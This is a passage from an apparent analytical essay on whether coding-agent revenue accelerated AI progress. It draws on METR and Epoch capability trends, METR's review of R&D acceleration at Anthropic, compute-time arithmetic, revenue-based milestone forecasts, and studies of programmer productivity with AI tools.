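The index rose fastest in 2024, when revenue grew most slowly. The pace in the last row depends on the end date, because the index jumps when new models are released. Epoch scored GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September, and including that score would raise the pace for 2026 to about 18 points a year. From the start of 2025 to Astra's release, the index rose by an average of between 14 and 15 points a year, much the same as before coding agents brought in any revenue.

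METR's time horizon, a narrower measure, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs for it. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, estimates that it grows about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. Epoch estimates a smaller acceleration of 40% and dates it to October 2024, also before Claude Code.

Some of that acceleration may come from how METR measures it. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), changing the set of tasks in January 2026 lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. The improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 therefore looked 2.4 to 3.6 times as large, although the models were the same.

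The time-horizon scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), which uses data on 228 tasks and 26 models, finds that AI models have almost as much trouble with two-minute tasks as with half-hour ones. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-4 (March 2023) at 3.5 minutes and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) at an hour, so models passed through the easier range at about the time the trend seemed to speed up.

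The uneven scale can't explain everything, because models kept improving quickly on longer tasks. By November 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 had reached a time horizon of about five hours, a doubling roughly every four months since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, though the horizons were much less certain.

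By spring 2026 METR's tasks were too easy for the best models, and METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that models did worse on work that requires judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful.

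Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such measures overstate what models can do at work. He writes that the length of internal OpenAI tasks that agents completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Both findings can be right, because METR's tasks mostly have answers that a program can check, and developers train their models on similar tasks.

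### A faster pace at Anthropic

The best evidence that AI progress sped up after coding revenue surged comes from inside Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Claude Code's run-rate revenue passed $1 billion at about the same time, in November 2025.

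But METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research. Customers' money therefore probably did not speed up Anthropic's progress by funding larger training runs, but it may have helped pay for the machines that run its internal agents.

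The size of the acceleration is uncertain. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that the released models alone could be read as a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change of pace. The case for a lasting change relies on models that Anthropic hasn't released.

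In a rough comparison using Epoch's public scores, Anthropic gained about 13 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. It then gained 22 points a year, 1.7 times as many, up to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If the second period instead ends with Claude Opus 5 in July, which scored slightly lower, the pace is 18 points a year, or 1.4 times the earlier one. Part of the faster gain came from catching up with competitors, because Sonnet 4.5 was 3 points behind GPT-5, whereas Fable 5 had the highest score of any model at its release.

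### What the dates can't show

Coding agents' revenue came too late to have caused the acceleration in 2024, but it may have affected the pace of progress since then.

One reason is that much of what Anthropic earned from programmers in early 2026 won't affect its models until 2027 or later, because the company orders most of its compute at least a year ahead.

Better models also bring in more revenue, so cause and effect run in both directions. You and Bye suggest that coding agents crossed a critical threshold around the release of Claude Opus 4.5. If revenue and capability rise together after a release like that, the dates alone can't show how much each contributed to the other.

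Revenue could matter a great deal even if progress is steady, because steady progress requires rapidly growing resources. Training compute for frontier models has grown by a factor of four to five each year, according to a summary of Epoch's research by the Longterm Wiki. At a factor of 4.5, and if the price of computing did not fall, a developer that spent $100 million on training would have to spend about $9 billion three years later. Without the customers who paid for most of Anthropic's research in 2026, progress might have slowed.

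### How much time does extra compute buy?

A model's capability depends on how much compute a developer has and how efficiently its methods use it. Researchers multiply the two to get effective compute. Suppose that hardware and spending increase compute 5-fold a year and better methods make it go 3 times as far, so that effective compute grows 15-fold. If a developer then gets k times as much compute as it would otherwise have had, and keeps that advantage, it reaches any given capability earlier by

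years gained = ln k ÷ ln g

where g is the yearly growth in effective compute. Doubling compute gains ln 2 ÷ ln 15, or 0.26 years, which is about three months. The developer has today what it would otherwise have had in three months' time.

The result depends on the assumed growth rates. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold a year, twice the improvement assumed above. Shortages of chips or electricity could instead slow growth.

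| Growth in effective compute per year | 10% more compute | Twice as much | Ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-fold (compute 5, methods 6) | 10 days | 2.4 months | 8 months |
| 15-fold (compute 5, methods 3) | 13 days | 3.1 months | 10 months |
| 6-fold (compute 2, methods 3) | 19 days | 4.6 months | 15 months |
| 3-fold (compute stops growing, methods 3) | 32 days | 7.6 months | 25 months |

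When compute is growing slowly, doubling it saves a developer more time because the same increase would otherwise take longer to arrive. But the shortages that slow growth also make it harder to buy twice as much. If additional compute costs three times the usual price, doubling the budget buys only a third more compute, which saves less than six weeks at 15-fold annual growth. If chipmakers can't increase supply at all, one developer can get more machines only if another gets fewer. The frontier then advances faster only if the buyer uses those machines better than the other developer would have.

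Claude Code's estimated contribution in the first half of 2026 equalled 36% of Anthropic's spending on research compute. If Anthropic had permanently lost that much research compute, the same formula gives a rough estimate that it would have reached each level of capability about two months later. The estimated contribution from all kinds of coding equalled 54% of that spending, and the corresponding delay would be about three and a half months.

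Both figures could be too high, because investors might have replaced the missing money, or too low, because coding revenue helped attract investors. The whole industry would have been delayed less, since OpenAI and Google would have kept developing AI.

A one-time doubling of compute brings every later model forward by the same three months, but a lasting increase in the pace of progress requires compute to grow at a higher rate. If compute grew 6-fold a year instead of 5-fold, effective compute would grow 18-fold a year and progress would be about 7% faster, or one extra point a year on Epoch's index. That change would be hard to detect for years, because Epoch's range of uncertainty for Claude Fable 5 is more than 6 points wide. Doubling the pace through compute alone would require 75-fold growth every year, so if Anthropic's progress did double, more compute for training could explain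 only a small part of it.

### Revenue as a forecasting tool

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, described three ways to estimate when AI will reach a milestone it calls Automated Coder. At that point, the leading AI developer would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. One of the three methods starts from that developer's revenue.

The group first fits a curve to past revenue and scores on Epoch's index, and finds that revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point gain. It then guesses how much the leading developer will be earning when it reaches the milestone, uses the curve to find the matching score, and estimates when models will reach that score. If scores rise 15 points a year, the past relationship implies that revenue will grow tenfold each year. The group expects Anthropic's growth to slow from that rate, and assumes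 its revenue is currently multiplying by 5 to 7 each year.

The relationship has changed over time. For OpenAI and Anthropic combined, a tenfold rise in revenue corresponded to a gain of 34 points at the 2024 pace, 19 at the 2025 pace and 14 at the early 2026 pace. Each point came with more revenue growth as agents became able to finish tasks that customers would pay for. The AI Futures Project notes that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much compute developers reserve for customers.

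It gives more weight to a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. All three methods produced similar dates, but the same people chose the inputs for each, and they admit their existing views may have biased their choices.

Anthropic's growth has since fallen to the bottom of the assumed range or below it. The Tech Portal reports 47% growth in the third quarter, which compounds to about 4.7 times a year (1.47⁴). That figure may be too high, because the comparison with the second quarter includes growth from May and June. Run-rate revenue rose from about $65 billion at the end of July to $81 billion at the end of October, a pace of 2.4 times a year. Growth was faster in October alone, at a pace of about 4.9 times a year.

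Suppose the leading developer's annual revenue starts at $65 billion and the milestone arrives when it reaches $1 trillion, a figure invented for illustration.

| Revenue growth per year | Time to reach $1 trillion | Time to reach $5 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 14 months | 23 months |
| 7 times | 17 months | 27 months |
| 5 times | 20 months | 32 months |
| 2.4 times | 37 months | 60 months |

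If a forecaster doesn't know whether the milestone corresponds to revenue of $1 trillion or $5 trillion, the predicted date is uncertain by about a year even if revenue grows fast. Revenue can also grow because more companies adopt an existing model, which does not bring the milestone closer. Extrapolating from revenue is more useful as a check on other forecasts than as a forecast on its own.

### Will customers keep paying?

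Revenue can grow because models improve or because more people adopt them, and You and Bye separate the two. Adoption slows once most of the likely customers have signed up. OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold after it launched ChatGPT and GPT-4, then threefold in 2024, and You and Bye think revenue from coding agents could slow in the same way.

Adoption among US businesses has already slowed. The share that pays for AI rose by only 0.4 percentage points in August 2026, to 56.1%, according to Ramp data cited in Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026). Fast revenue growth from such businesses now depends mainly on existing customers spending more, which they have reason to do only if they get enough in return.

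*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines one software company that put no limit on its programmers' AI use. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling pull requests (proposed code changes) per programmer within a year. The average programmer submitted 21.2 a month before the goal and 44.3 in April 2026.

AI did not cause all of that increase. He and colleagues compared each programmer's output before and after they started using AI, and accounted for other changes at the company by comparing them with programmers whose AI use hadn't changed. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two other statistical methods gave much smaller average effects of 14% and 18%, and the 18% was not statistically significant. He and colleagues think these methods understate a benefit that grows with practice. In code repositories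 created before 2022, the gain was only about 12% and also not statistically significant.

The company's monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per programmer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, while pull requests per programmer rose about 1.7-fold. Each additional pull request cost roughly $45 in Claude fees. The $856 is about 4% of the monthly cost of an engineer who costs $250,000 a year. The tool paid for itself if a tenth of the estimated 46% increase in output was worth as much as the engineer's usual work.

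That leaves out the work of checking the code. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, and the share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68% as automated review took over. The company did not undo a larger share of its changes, which suggests that quality didn't collapse, but this measure doesn't count faults that nobody has found yet.

This company could probably keep spending $856 a month, but it can't keep increasing that at the same rate. Another 20-fold rise would bring the bill to about $17,000 a month, more than four-fifths of what the engineer costs.

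More code doesn't always mean more finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub. Those who had adopted every kind of AI tool saved 180% more changes, worked on 50% more projects and released 30% more software. The researchers also found more new apps in four marketplaces, but no increase in how much people used the apps in the first three months.

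They attribute the gap to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, meaning that one is a poor substitute for the other. In a simplified, one-stage version of their model where code and human work count equally, 2.8 times as much code raises finished output by 24%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. Customers would then gain almost nothing from agents that only write more code, but could gain a lot from agents that also take over reviewing and releasing it.

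The study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use or sell to other companies. Such software may be valuable without appearing in an app store, and it probably accounts for much of the spending on coding agents. The evidence that extra code has limited value is therefore stronger than the evidence that demand will soon fall.

How much companies will pay per programmer also limits the market. Assuming there are 30 million programmers, employers would spend $60 billion a year on AI at $2,000 per programmer, the average William Blair projects. At the $856 a month in He and colleagues' study, they would spend about $308 billion a year. But many programmers work in countries with much lower pay, and Uber and Meta have already restrained use.

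Once its commitments increase, Anthropic alone would need about $207 billion in annual revenue to keep spending the same share of it on compute. Even if every programmer used only Claude, William Blair's average per programmer would not add up to that much, so Anthropic would have to earn most of it from other kinds of work.
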